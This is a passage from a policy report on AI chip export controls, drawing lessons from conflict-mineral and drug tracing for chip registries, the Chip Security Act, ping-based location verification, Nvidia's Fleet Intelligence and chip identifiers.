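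Competition between schemes also weakens the quantity check. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month and its owner obtains tags for 10 tonnes from each of two schemes. The amount looks plausible to either scheme, but the owner can now sell 10 tonnes of smuggled ore. ITSCI recognized this danger in 2025 and suspended tags for several mining companies that used more than one scheme, until they agreed on suitable controls.

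#### Testing the ore itself

A laboratory can sometimes check the origin of ore without relying on its tag. Germany spent millions of dollars developing an "analytical fingerprint", which compares a sample's chemical composition with that of known mines. Rwanda questioned its reliability and has repeatedly refused to use it, according to an expert interviewed by Global Witness, so nobody has used the method for its intended purpose.

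Exporters already have laboratories measure how much metal their coltan contains, since this affects the price. Global Witness saw one Rwandan sample with a tantalum grade above 41%, much higher than is typical of the country's ore. A high grade would give an inspector good reason to ask which mine the ore came from, though it doesn't prove smuggling. The laboratory company said it could not comment.

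### What the smelter audits missed

All eight smelters that Global Witness identified passed an RMI audit in 2024 or 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period when M23 held Rubaya. Global Witness believes that at least four of the smelters probably processed coltan from there. For two smelters, the audit reports indicated no purchases from high-risk areas, although trade data suggested that both had bought coltan from Rwanda.

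Auditors struggle mainly because they examine one smelter at a time. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month but sells 8 tonnes a month to each of four smelters. Each auditor sees a plausible purchase of 8 tonnes, although the mine has sold 32. An auditor could detect the excess only by adding up all the mine's sales, but smelters and auditors usually don't know who else buys from the mine or how much.

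The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) defends the audits by arguing that shipping records can't reliably show where ore came from or when it was mined. RMI told Global Witness that at least one shipment had spent over a year in a warehouse, so ore that arrived in 2024 might predate M23's takeover. RMI's auditors review hundreds or thousands of transactions at a smelter. These are reasonable objections to claims about particular smelters, but reviewing more transactions at the same smelter doesn't show what the mine sold to other buyers. RMI has begun discussing how it might use wider trade data, which could help show those sales.

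ITSCI and RMI both stress that a successful audit doesn't certify metal as conflict-free, and RMI's standard contains a disclaimer to that effect. Companies still rely on the audits when someone questions their suppliers. Samsung, for example, told Global Witness that it had no concerns about a Chinese smelter and referred to the smelter's RMI audit. In 2025 the EU recognized the audit program under its regulation, so importers can cite it as evidence that they have met their obligations.

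Nvidia and other companies list some of the four smelters in their supply chains. Some AI servers may therefore contain tantalum from Rubaya, though nobody could tell by examining them.

### What companies can find out

Every year GAO examined a random sample of the reports companies file with the SEC. In 2023, about 63% of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of those that went on to due diligence, an estimated 62% reported that they could not determine the source.

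This share has not clearly improved. It was 67% for 2015, according to GAO (2016), and 53% for 2022, according to an earlier edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. The estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the differences between years may be due to chance. In 2015 about 97% of the companies that did due diligence could not say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, which is what Congress most wanted to know.

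The Commerce Department had to report on the world's smelters but could not determine which of them processed minerals that financed armed groups, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026).

Some of this ignorance is unavoidable for a company that buys finished components from hundreds of suppliers. But the law also gives companies little reason to keep looking, because they are allowed to report that they could not determine the source, and finding a link to an armed group would only create bad publicity. Still, industry representatives told GAO that the rule has made companies more careful about their supply chains, and it has probably persuaded many to ask smelters about their sources for the first time.

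#### Enforcement and legal status

In April 2017, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that filed only the basic form and left out their due diligence. The statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still take action, but it remained in place in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* that most companies have kept filing the full report, partly because they weren't sure how to apply the statement. Still, the number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022 before rising slightly in 2023.

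Republicans in Congress want to end the requirement. A bill to repeal it, H.R. 7085, passed the House and went to the Senate, according to CDX's *U.S. Congress* (2026). In June 2026 French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, asked President Trump to terminate the rule, or at least revise or waive it. They argued that it costs too much, has not produced reliable information, and benefits China by driving American companies out of Central Africa.

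The president may waive the rule in the interest of national security. Terminating it is harder to justify, because the law allows termination only when armed groups no longer benefit from the mineral trade, and M23 clearly still benefits.

### Did the law reduce violence?

Researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing Congolese territories that the law was likely to affect with territories where it should have mattered less. If violence rose by more in the first group after Congress passed the law, they attribute the difference to the law. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between territories, such as geography, and for events that affected the whole region equally.

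The economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim used this design in a 2017 paper on the law's effects before 2013. They found that looting and violence against civilians increased and that battles shifted toward gold-mining areas. They suggest that armed groups robbed people to make up for lost income from tin, tantalum and tungsten. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt reported in 2018 that battles, looting and violence against civilians had increased in territories with an average number of gold mines.

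Gold was an attractive alternative for armed groups. It is easy to carry, and a refiner can separate it from the rock that would help identify its source. Much of Congo's gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, outside the reach of the SEC rule.

In a 2023 paper covering a longer period, Jeffrey Bloem found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. He also found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%. Miners who lost their jobs may have joined armed groups because they had few other ways to earn a living.

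GAO applied Parker and Vadheim's method to monthly data from July 2004 to December 2022 and found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. In affected territories with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the years before the law. A separate analysis of eight neighboring countries found no likely effect.

#### How far to trust these results

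These studies support each other less than their number suggests, because GAO copied the earlier method and a flaw in that method would affect both. One possible flaw is that it is hard to separate the law's effects from those of a mining ban. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just after Congress passed the law, and the researchers used the ban to help decide which territories the law had affected. The six-month ban could explain some of the looting in the first years, but is a less convincing explanation for violence a decade later.

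Other events make comparisons between territories less reliable over longer periods. New armed groups emerged after 2016 and M23 returned in 2021, and both affected some territories more than others. GAO's data on violence also rely partly on media reports, which miss some events. The SEC disagreed with some of GAO's findings and criticized its methods. GAO made some adjustments, which did not materially change the results.

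A 2024 paper by Bok Baik and colleagues is more favorable to the law. They studied the period after companies began filing reports in 2014, whereas the other researchers generally started from the law's passage in 2010. Conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

The different starting dates may explain much of the disagreement. Many buyers left the region in the early years, so miners lost work and armed groups lost income. A Rwandan minister complained to Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. By 2014 tagging had spread, and a mine that kept armed groups away had a better chance of selling its ore.

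Observers in the region also report some improvement at those mines. A 2017 State Department cable credited tracing with reducing the presence of armed groups there. A Belgian research institute visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 and found interference by armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of the gold sites. Tracing is only one possible reason for the difference, since gold is also easier to steal and smuggle.

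The shift toward gold is the most consistent finding, and it fits armed groups' incentives. The overall effect on violence is much less certain, though none of these studies found a general reduction. Experts told GAO that they would not have expected a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence. Armed groups also tax crops, households and roads, and many are fighting over land or ethnic grievances.

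### Lessons for AI chips

The tags in Rwanda certified any ore that people put in the bag, and the serial-number stickers in the alleged Supermicro scheme likewise certified any machine they were stuck on. A chip registry should therefore not rely on labels if inspectors can read an identifier from the chip itself.

A quantity check would work much better for chips than for ore. Nvidia has exact sales records, while ITSCI has to estimate how much coltan a Rwandan mine can produce, and smuggled ore can go undetected if the amount is within the margin of error. But someone would still have to add up the chips at all of a customer's sites. If each inspector sees only one data center, a company could show the same chips to two inspectors, much as a mine can sell each of four smelters as much ore as it could plausibly produce in total. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the chips' identifiers,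 which they can't do with ore.

Smelters also come much later in the mineral supply chain than TSMC does in the chip supply chain. A capacitor maker can't use smuggled ore until a smelter has processed it, so the authorities have a late chance to stop it, though auditors have used that chance poorly. A smuggled server is ready to use when it arrives, so the authorities have no similar chance to stop it.

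A disclosure rule for chips would probably fail for the same reason section 1502 did if companies could satisfy it by reporting that they didn't know where their chips had gone. The rule would need a consequence for missing chips, such as halting further sales to a buyer until it accounts for them.

Regulators should also expect smugglers to look for a substitute, as Congo's armed groups did with gold. If a registry covers only the newest processors, demand is likely to move to older chips or to rented computing power abroad. The registry might still be worthwhile, since older chips are slower, but a fall in smuggling of the registered models would overstate its benefit.

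## What would proposals to track AI chips require?

Three main proposals would track AI chips after the first sale. A chip registry would list every advanced AI chip and its current owner. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass as part of the annual defense bill, would require some way of confirming that exported chips have not gone to China or another restricted destination. Nvidia's plan, announced in November 2026, would make cloud companies outside the United States run software that reports where their GPUs are.

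The three could work together. A registry needs a way to check that its entries are true, and a location check needs a list of where each chip should be.

### A chip registry

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, proposed a US registry of AI chips before the 2024 election. Manufacturers would register each new chip, and anyone who later transferred one would report the transfer to BIS. Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to Supermicro, which builds it into a server and sells the server to a company in Malaysia. Nvidia would register the chip and report the first sale, and Supermicro would report the second. If the Malaysian company resold the server, it would have to report that too.

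Registration would be the easy part. Nvidia and its American rival AMD had more than 95% of the market at the time, so BIS would have needed to deal with only two or three companies. Most other designers kept their chips and rented out access to them. Those chips matter less for smuggling because no customer takes possession of them, but a government that wants to locate large amounts of computing power would have to register them too.

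Reporting transfers is harder, mainly for legal reasons. The United States already makes American companies report transfers of some military goods under its arms-export rules. Convergence Analysis treated this as a precedent but found none for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The likely legal basis is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology. If a company failed to report, BIS could cut off its American supplies, including future AI chips. Convergence Analysis called this use of the rule a drastic expansion and expected allies to object to American surveillance of their trade.

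The expansion would be less drastic today. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access already extends its license requirement to later resales. Reporting a resale adds little burden for a company that already needs permission to make it. Allies might still dislike an American database of their companies' purchases.

A registry alone would probably not have stopped the alleged Supermicro scheme. Company-1 wanted to look like the final user, so it would have reported no resale, and the registry would have listed it as the owner of servers that were already on their way to China. A registry is more useful after a diverted server is found. Officials could have looked up the serial numbers that journalists found in Chinese loan filings, learned which company last reported owning each server, and started their inquiries with that company.

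Convergence Analysis doubted that on-chip security features could solve this problem, because they are difficult to build and people could probably bypass them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a central registry with software that checks a chip's distance from known servers, and finds that the software would be feasible and relatively cheap.

### The Chip Security Act

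Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and its wording has changed several times since. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) set out a full draft that August. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the main parts of the committee's text and criticizes them, but Rehman has no legal training.

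#### Which chips it covers

The August 2025 draft covers chips and computers that fall under four export-control codes (3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers). It leaves out products that their makers don't market for AI data centers. It also exempts companies that only fabricate chips, so TSMC would have no duties under it.

The bill applies when someone exports a covered product, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The last two are essential because many of these chips never enter the United States, and a rule limited to American exports would miss them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States", which would leave the same gap.

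The bill would not require a location check for chips already abroad unless someone moved or transferred them, so it would do little about chips already smuggled into China.

#### What counts as location verification

Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product. The term is misleading, because the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The August draft lists these options:

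- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips under secure control
- ping-based location verification, which uses the timing of a chip's replies to limit how far away it can be
- anything else that Commerce finds can establish location "with significant confidence"

Commerce decides which of these to accept, and a product needs only one, so it is hard to predict how strict the law would be. Commerce would learn a lot more about where chips are by insisting on pings or thorough audits than by accepting many certifications, which are companies' own statements, though the draft limits certification to American companies and their subsidiaries.

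Rehman objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The alleged Supermicro scheme supports this objection, because the brokers would have found it much harder to relabel the replicas if inspectors had arrived without warning.

#### The duty to report

In the August draft, a company with an export license must promptly tell BIS if it "obtains credible information" that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user, or shows signs of tampering. A company that avoids looking for such information would have nothing to report. The American conflict-minerals rule has much the same weakness.

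The committee's version is much better on this point. Exporters would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, the mechanism still can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of restricted destinations. Missing confirmation therefore counts as a warning sign, and an exporter can't comply by not knowing where a chip is. However, BIS would also receive reports about many chips that are merely broken or offline.

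#### Deadlines and staff

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require mechanisms, and the committee extended this to a year. Commerce would have two years from enactment to study stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, basic checks could begin as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. Commerce could decide against the stronger ones, because the committee changed "shall" to "may".

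Commerce could move faster than these maximum times. Rehman blames industry pressure for the delays, but that is a guess. The DSCSA's history suggests that short deadlines don't guarantee quick results, although a chip law would require far fewer companies to connect their systems.

BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). These employees would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention inspections abroad, so if Commerce chose on-site audits, exporters would presumably have to arrange most of them. Companies that make, sell or transfer covered chips without needing a license would also have to give Commerce information on request.

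This information could form the basis of a registry. The bill allows Commerce to record the location and end user of every covered chip but doesn't require it to. The August draft still contains a bracketed question about what the record is, which suggests that the details weren't settled. Rehman wants to make the record mandatory, partly because it could later help governments verify an international treaty on AI. A mandatory record would also make the location checks more useful, since knowing a chip's location is of little use to officials who don't know where the chip should be.

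#### Status in Congress

The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two other bills aimed at China. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other, the MATCH Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

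Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. The negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, and its details may differ from earlier versions.

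### How ping-based location verification works

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies at once, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to cover the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

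Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, half the round trip is 5 milliseconds, and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Some connections, such as microwave links, carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. A cautious inspector would therefore use 300,000 km per second, which gives a limit of 1,500 km.

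The result is a maximum distance, not an estimate of the chip's location. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself add delays, which can make a nearby chip look far away. The chip's owner can add more delay but can't make the chip look nearer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. This helps regulators, since a smuggler wants a chip in China to look as if it were still in Malaysia.

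Suppose a company is allowed to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore, about 300 km away, gets a reply from the chip in 8 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, the chip could be at most 1,200 km from the server. Hainan, the island off China's south coast, is more than 1,800 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so the chip is in neither place. The reply time doesn't show whether the chip is still in Kuala Lumpur or has moved to another Malaysian city, but for export controls that often matters less than whether it is in China.

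If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km from the server, a range that includes all of Malaysia and nearly all of China. The chip may have left the country, or the network may have been busy. The server can test again later, and a single fast reply is enough to show that the chip was still in the country at that moment. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

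The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a move across the border. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually accurate enough to identify the country but not the building.

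#### Why the reply must come from the chip

Timing shows only the distance to the machine that answered. If any computer could answer, a smuggler could leave an ordinary one in Kuala Lumpur and send the chip to China. The chip therefore has to sign its reply with a secret key that no other device has. The server includes a new random number in each message, and the chip signs that number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

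Identifying a chip by its key works only if the key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying a chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

### CSET's assessment of the options

In 2026, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the main ways of locating a chip. Feldgoise described their findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, so that officials can check the result themselves; accurate enough to be useful; secure, so that a dishonest owner cannot easily defeat it; and repeatable, so that officials can use it again and again.

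CSET divides the methods into five families: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation covers three quite different techniques.

| Method | How it works | Does it meet all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | No |
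| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's hardware | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | Software infers a position from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Ping-based geolocation | A server times the chip's replies | Yes |

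None of the rejected methods is secure enough, and some are also hard to verify or too inaccurate. GPS, for example, is much more precise than a ping, but IAPS considers it easier to falsify.

The distinction between physical and video inspection is less clear than the table suggests. If the Supermicro indictment is right, replicas with real labels were ready for inspectors who came in person. A visit is secure only if the inspector either runs the machines and reads the chips' identifiers or opens the machines. An inspector who only counts labeled boxes learns little more than they would from video.

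CSET recommends that BIS initially allow any method that meets all four criteria. This standard is stricter than the Chip Security Act, which also lets Commerce accept company certifications. Faisal's summary of the measure in the defense bill mentions "inventory monitoring" as an alternative to location tracking. If this means the kind of software that CSET rejected, exporters could comply by using a method that a dishonest buyer can defeat.

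CSET prefers pings to visits, partly because its simulations found them more cost-effective, and would use visits mainly to follow up on suspicious results. It doesn't expect either to end smuggling. Feldgoise argues that location checks would give BIS leads to investigate and force smugglers to spend money evading them, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. This modest claim is believable, because BIS has very few people abroad and even an imperfect list of suspicious sites would help it decide where to send them.

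### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Nvidia may not wait for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

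Nvidia first offered the software in 2025 as a free service for customers who wanted to monitor their GPUs. It shows where a company's GPUs are, reports faults, and uses cryptography to check that the hardware and software are genuine. It estimates location by combining data from the servers with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

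The software currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The new requirement should raise the number monitored considerably, but it could miss some buyers. In the alleged Supermicro and Thai schemes, companies bought servers supposedly for their own use. Such buyers might not count as neoclouds, and dishonest ones would have good reason to avoid being classified that way.

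Fleet Intelligence also needs a server that is running and connected. It would not have shown Nvidia what was in the boxes that Megaspeed allegedly refused to open, because a boxed server sends no data. But Nvidia knows how many GPUs it sold, so it could compare that number with the number sending data and ask the customer about the rest. The requirement will be much more useful if Nvidia stops selling to customers who can't explain a shortfall.

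Nvidia has mixed motives. It earns money from the customers it would be checking, and it defended Megaspeed publicly long after it stopped supplying the company. But it also faces a Senate investigation and has an interest in showing it can police its customers. Before announcing the requirement, Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

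### The nearest drug and mineral counterparts

Each proposal resembles something that regulators or companies have already tried with medicines or ore.

| Proposal | Nearest counterpart | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | US drug tracing under the DSCSA | Sellers record who bought each unit | One central database instead of separate company records |
| Chip Security Act, with pings | The EU pharmacy scan | A trusted computer checks each unit's identity | It tests location, repeatedly, and the holder may not want the check |
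| Chip Security Act, with audits | Audits of smelters | An auditor visits a site where many units collect | Inspectors can identify each chip, but not ore after smelting |
| Chip Security Act, with certifications | Conflict-mineral reports to the SEC | The government relies on a company's own account | The company must control the chips itself |
| Fleet Intelligence | ITSCI's tagging of ore | Industry runs the scheme | Nvidia knows exactly how many units it sold |

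Unlike the EU's pharmacy scan, a ping can give a reliable result without an honest participant, because the owner can't make the chip appear closer than it is. But the owner still has to let the chip respond, and the holder of a smuggled chip has a strong reason to keep it offline.

Tracing a chip through a registry would also be faster than tracing a drug in the United States, because an official could see every reported owner at once instead of asking each in turn. This would help most when a chip turns up somewhere unexpected, but keeping the records in one database would not correct false entries.

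### Objections and replies

#### Feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this rests on Foster's word.

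Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated the timing method on H100s, and Nvidia now plans to require software that uses communication delays. A data center without an internet connection can't answer pings, but the bill lets Commerce accept audits instead. The method therefore appears feasible, but it is still untested on millions of chips, some of whose owners would try to defeat it.

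Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and no location check can distinguish the two. But a chip that has physically moved to China is a problem whoever uses it, so the objection isn't a reason to reject the bill. Officials need other evidence, such as customer records, to deal with remote use.

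#### New security weaknesses

Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a hacker who gained control of it could shut down a hospital's or an army's computers. Software that only answers pings is less dangerous, but it still adds network-connected code that can contain flaws.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by a group that campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" these features. This overstates the passage it quotes, under which nobody may interpret the bill as requiring Commerce to demand a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's function. The bill wouldn't force a company to build a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit one. Still, the passage answers the claim that the bill mandates kill switches. Under the August draft, Commerce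 also need not require any location hardware in the chip, and it must study whether stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities before requiring them.

#### Lost foreign trust

Foreign buyers may prefer chips that don't report to an American company or government. The Washington think tank CSIS asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If many customers switched to Chinese chips, the United States would lose sales, as well as influence over how those customers use AI.

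Supporters reply that tracking could lead to more exports. According to the CAIS Action Fund, BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let smugglers take more. If BIS could check where chips are, it could safely approve more sales. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about new US rules "vilifying an entire region", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

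The reply depends on BIS relaxing its rules. The August draft encourages this, for example by directing Commerce to develop faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a license. Recent policy has gone the other way, with new license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. If buyers get tracking without easier access, the objection will be much stronger.

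#### Chinese suspicion of backdoors

China's government has criticized the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had already raised security concerns in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

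A tracking law would strengthen these suspicions, because legal exports to China would also need a location check. But Nvidia would probably lose few sales there, since Beijing has already restricted imports of the H200 and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Similar suspicions in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would cost Nvidia more, since it still sells freely to many buyers there. Open code could reassure some of these buyers. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can examine what it collects, which they can't easily do with the chip's firmware.

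## Can a chip's identity be moved or faked?

A registry entry or a location check is useful only if it refers to the right chip. A printed label is easy to move to another machine. An identifier fused into the silicon stays with the chip, but anyone who has read it can repeat it. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy, but it can prove the chip's identity only while the chip is running and its owner lets it respond.

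### Printed labels

Anyone can read a label, even when the machine is off, and the serial numbers on labels have provided some of the best public evidence of diversion. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center had a system with 72 Blackwell chips that was built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Bloomberg's reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to a late-2025 sale to a Malaysian customer, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, and believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments.

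The trace was quick, but it began about a year after the sale. Serial numbers often help only after the fact, because someone has to find the machine first (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

A label doesn't reliably identify a product, because people can move or replace it. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, real labels ended up on replicas. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the reverse, in a case announced in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on genuine GPUs with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. A customs officer who compared the labels with the papers might have found nothing wrong, although the chips still carried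 their original identifiers.

Labels also identify the part they are attached to, which may not be the processor. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. A processor can therefore outlast the board whose number appears on the invoice.

### Identifiers fused into the silicon

Manufacturers write an electronic chip ID (ECID) by permanently changing tiny fuses in the silicon, usually while testing the wafer, before cutting it into dies. The ID typically contains the wafer's lot and number, the die's coordinates on the wafer and the test program version, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. Only one die can come from, say, lot 4471, wafer 12, column 5, row 3, so the ID is unique.

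To read the ID, an inspector needs to power the chip and normally connect to test pins on the circuit board. C.J. Clark, who chaired the group behind the 2013 standard for these IDs, told IEEE-USA InSight that buyers can use inexpensive tools to check the ID against the markings on the package. He also suggested checking IDs against a list of stolen chips, as banks do with stolen notes. An export inspector could similarly compare the IDs in a server with the manufacturer's build record. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the chips or the label, though an honest repair could be the reason.

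The fuses only change in one direction, so tampering could damage an ID but could not easily turn it into a different valid one. The bigger weakness is that the ID isn't secret. An inspector who connects a reader to the chip has good reason to believe the result, but an official who receives the ID over the internet doesn't, because any computer could have sent it. Semiconductor Engineering reports that ECIDs are no longer adequate for security on their own.

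### Secret keys

A chip can prove its identity from a distance by using a secret key to sign a new random number for each check, as in ping-based location verification. The checker tests the signature with the matching public key. Every H100 has its own key for this purpose.

The checker also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia provides this through NVIDIA Device Identity Services, a system of digital certificates. The documentation for one of Nvidia's network switches describes such a system. A root key at Nvidia certifies a second key at its headquarters, which certifies a key for each factory, and the factory certifies each device. Someone who trusts the root key can check that an unfamiliar switch is genuine by following this chain of certificates.

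A valid signature proves that a device with the right key has just replied. It doesn't show who is using the chip, and it shows the chip's rough location only if the checker also times the reply. A server packed in a box can't reply. Intel offers a service for checking Nvidia GPUs, and says the evidence it uses comes from Nvidia's driver running on the same server as the GPU. Intel then forwards the evidence to Nvidia for verification, so the customer still has to trust Nvidia.

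Outsiders have limited ways to check whether that trust is justified. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of how the H100's generation of chips protects data, pieces together the design from scattered sources because Nvidia publishes no full specification. This may not bother BIS, but a foreign government relying on the same signatures to verify a treaty would probably want to see more of the design.

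The system fails if someone extracts a chip's key or persuades a factory to certify the wrong device. Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes test equipment, warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that secrets extracted from a discarded processor could let another one take over its identity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that making AI chips tamper-proof still faces major technical challenges. But every chip has a different key, so extracting one doesn't expose the others. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to extract 10,000 keys, which may cost too much even if a well-equipped laboratory can extract one.

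| | Printed label | Fused ID | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Someone attached this label | This die came from a particular place on a particular wafer | A device with this chip's key has just replied |
| Who can read it | Anyone who can see it | Someone with access to the board and a suitable reader | Anyone the owner lets contact the running server |
| Does the chip need power? | No | Yes | Yes, in a working server |
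| Main remaining failure | Someone moves or replaces the label | Someone repeats the number without having the chip | Someone extracts the key, or the owner keeps the chip offline |

### Committing TSMC to its list of chips

Fused IDs are much more useful if there is a trustworthy list of all existing IDs. The blogger nacicankaya proposes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to such a list. The commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the chips but would expose any later change to the list.

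The code comes from a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody can in practice find two texts with the same code. Suppose TSMC has made only four chips, called A, B, C and D:

1. TSMC hashes each chip's ID, which gives four codes.
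2. It joins the codes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D. This leaves two codes.
3. It joins those two codes and hashes them once more. The final code is called the root, and TSMC publishes only that.

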